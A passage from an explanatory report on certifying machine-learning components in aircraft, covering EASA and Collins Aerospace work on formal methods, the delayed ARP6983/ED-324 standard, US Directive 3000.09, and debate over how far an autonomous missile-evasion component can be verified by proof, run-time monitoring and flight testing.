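The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, studied this problem with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. According to EASA's summary of their April 2023 report, they concluded that formal methods can help to show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools had to handle larger problems before manufacturers could rely on them. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error is far less urgent than one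 made while evading a missile. In slides, Collins Aerospace (2023) called formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" with key certification objectives, which is a proposal and not yet a rule.

The planned standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave the committee's target at that time as June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, the method Niu and colleagues used to train their evasion policies, is due in June 2027.

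EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, it proposed detailed trustworthiness requirements for AI systems that assist people or work with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems will be covered later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present, the nearest civil equivalent to an uncrewed jet that evades on its own. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

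EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that it expects manufacturers to control changes to a system and monitor its performance in service, which bears on the sixth premise. How much evidence is enough remains unsettled. NASA (2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a learned aircraft component needs, but calls its further suggestions preliminary.

None of these civil rules binds a combat aircraft, although military programmes often adopt DO-178C. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, along with realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but not a formal proof. After a software change, testers must confirm that safety features still work and identify any new operating states. For a rule-based agent, a model checker could list those states. The directive is mainly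 about weapons that select and attack targets, so it applies to an evasion component only as part of an armed aircraft.

### Whether anyone can verify military autonomy

Camacho argues that nobody can test all the conditions an autonomous military system may meet, or prove it correct in every scenario. Javorsek's slides similarly describe the verification of deep reinforcement learning as "unbounded". Both are right about a whole aircraft at war, because nobody can list everything an enemy might do to the sensors, and no proof can establish that a specification is complete.

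The claim is too strong for a single component and a stated property, since three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026. Camacho also writes that deep-learning models, unlike ordinary software, do not always give the same output for the same input. But a trained network with fixed coefficients does give the same output if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order. The variation that Szász and colleagues measured came from the machines and software libraries, and a manufacturer can hold both constant.

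Javorsek and Camacho both recommend limits on behaviour that engineers cannot predict. Javorsek's slides include a flowchart for deciding whether a system is ready for flight tests. Testers must be able to predict the system's outputs or bound them physically. If they can do neither, they must redesign the system or the test. Camacho recommends run-time assurance, with a fallback that takes over when the AI's uncertainty is too high. He would also use data from service to improve the system, and have engineers validate each update before it reaches the aircraft.

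But a run-time monitor depends on the same sensors and the same assumptions about the enemy, so it still needs the second and third premises. Javorsek also wants far more flight testing. In 2022 the Air Force had one main aircraft for testing combat autonomy, and he proposed equipping full squadrons and flying thousands of hours. Even 3,000 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that an evasion component fails less than about once in 1,000 hours against the kinds of attack in the tests.
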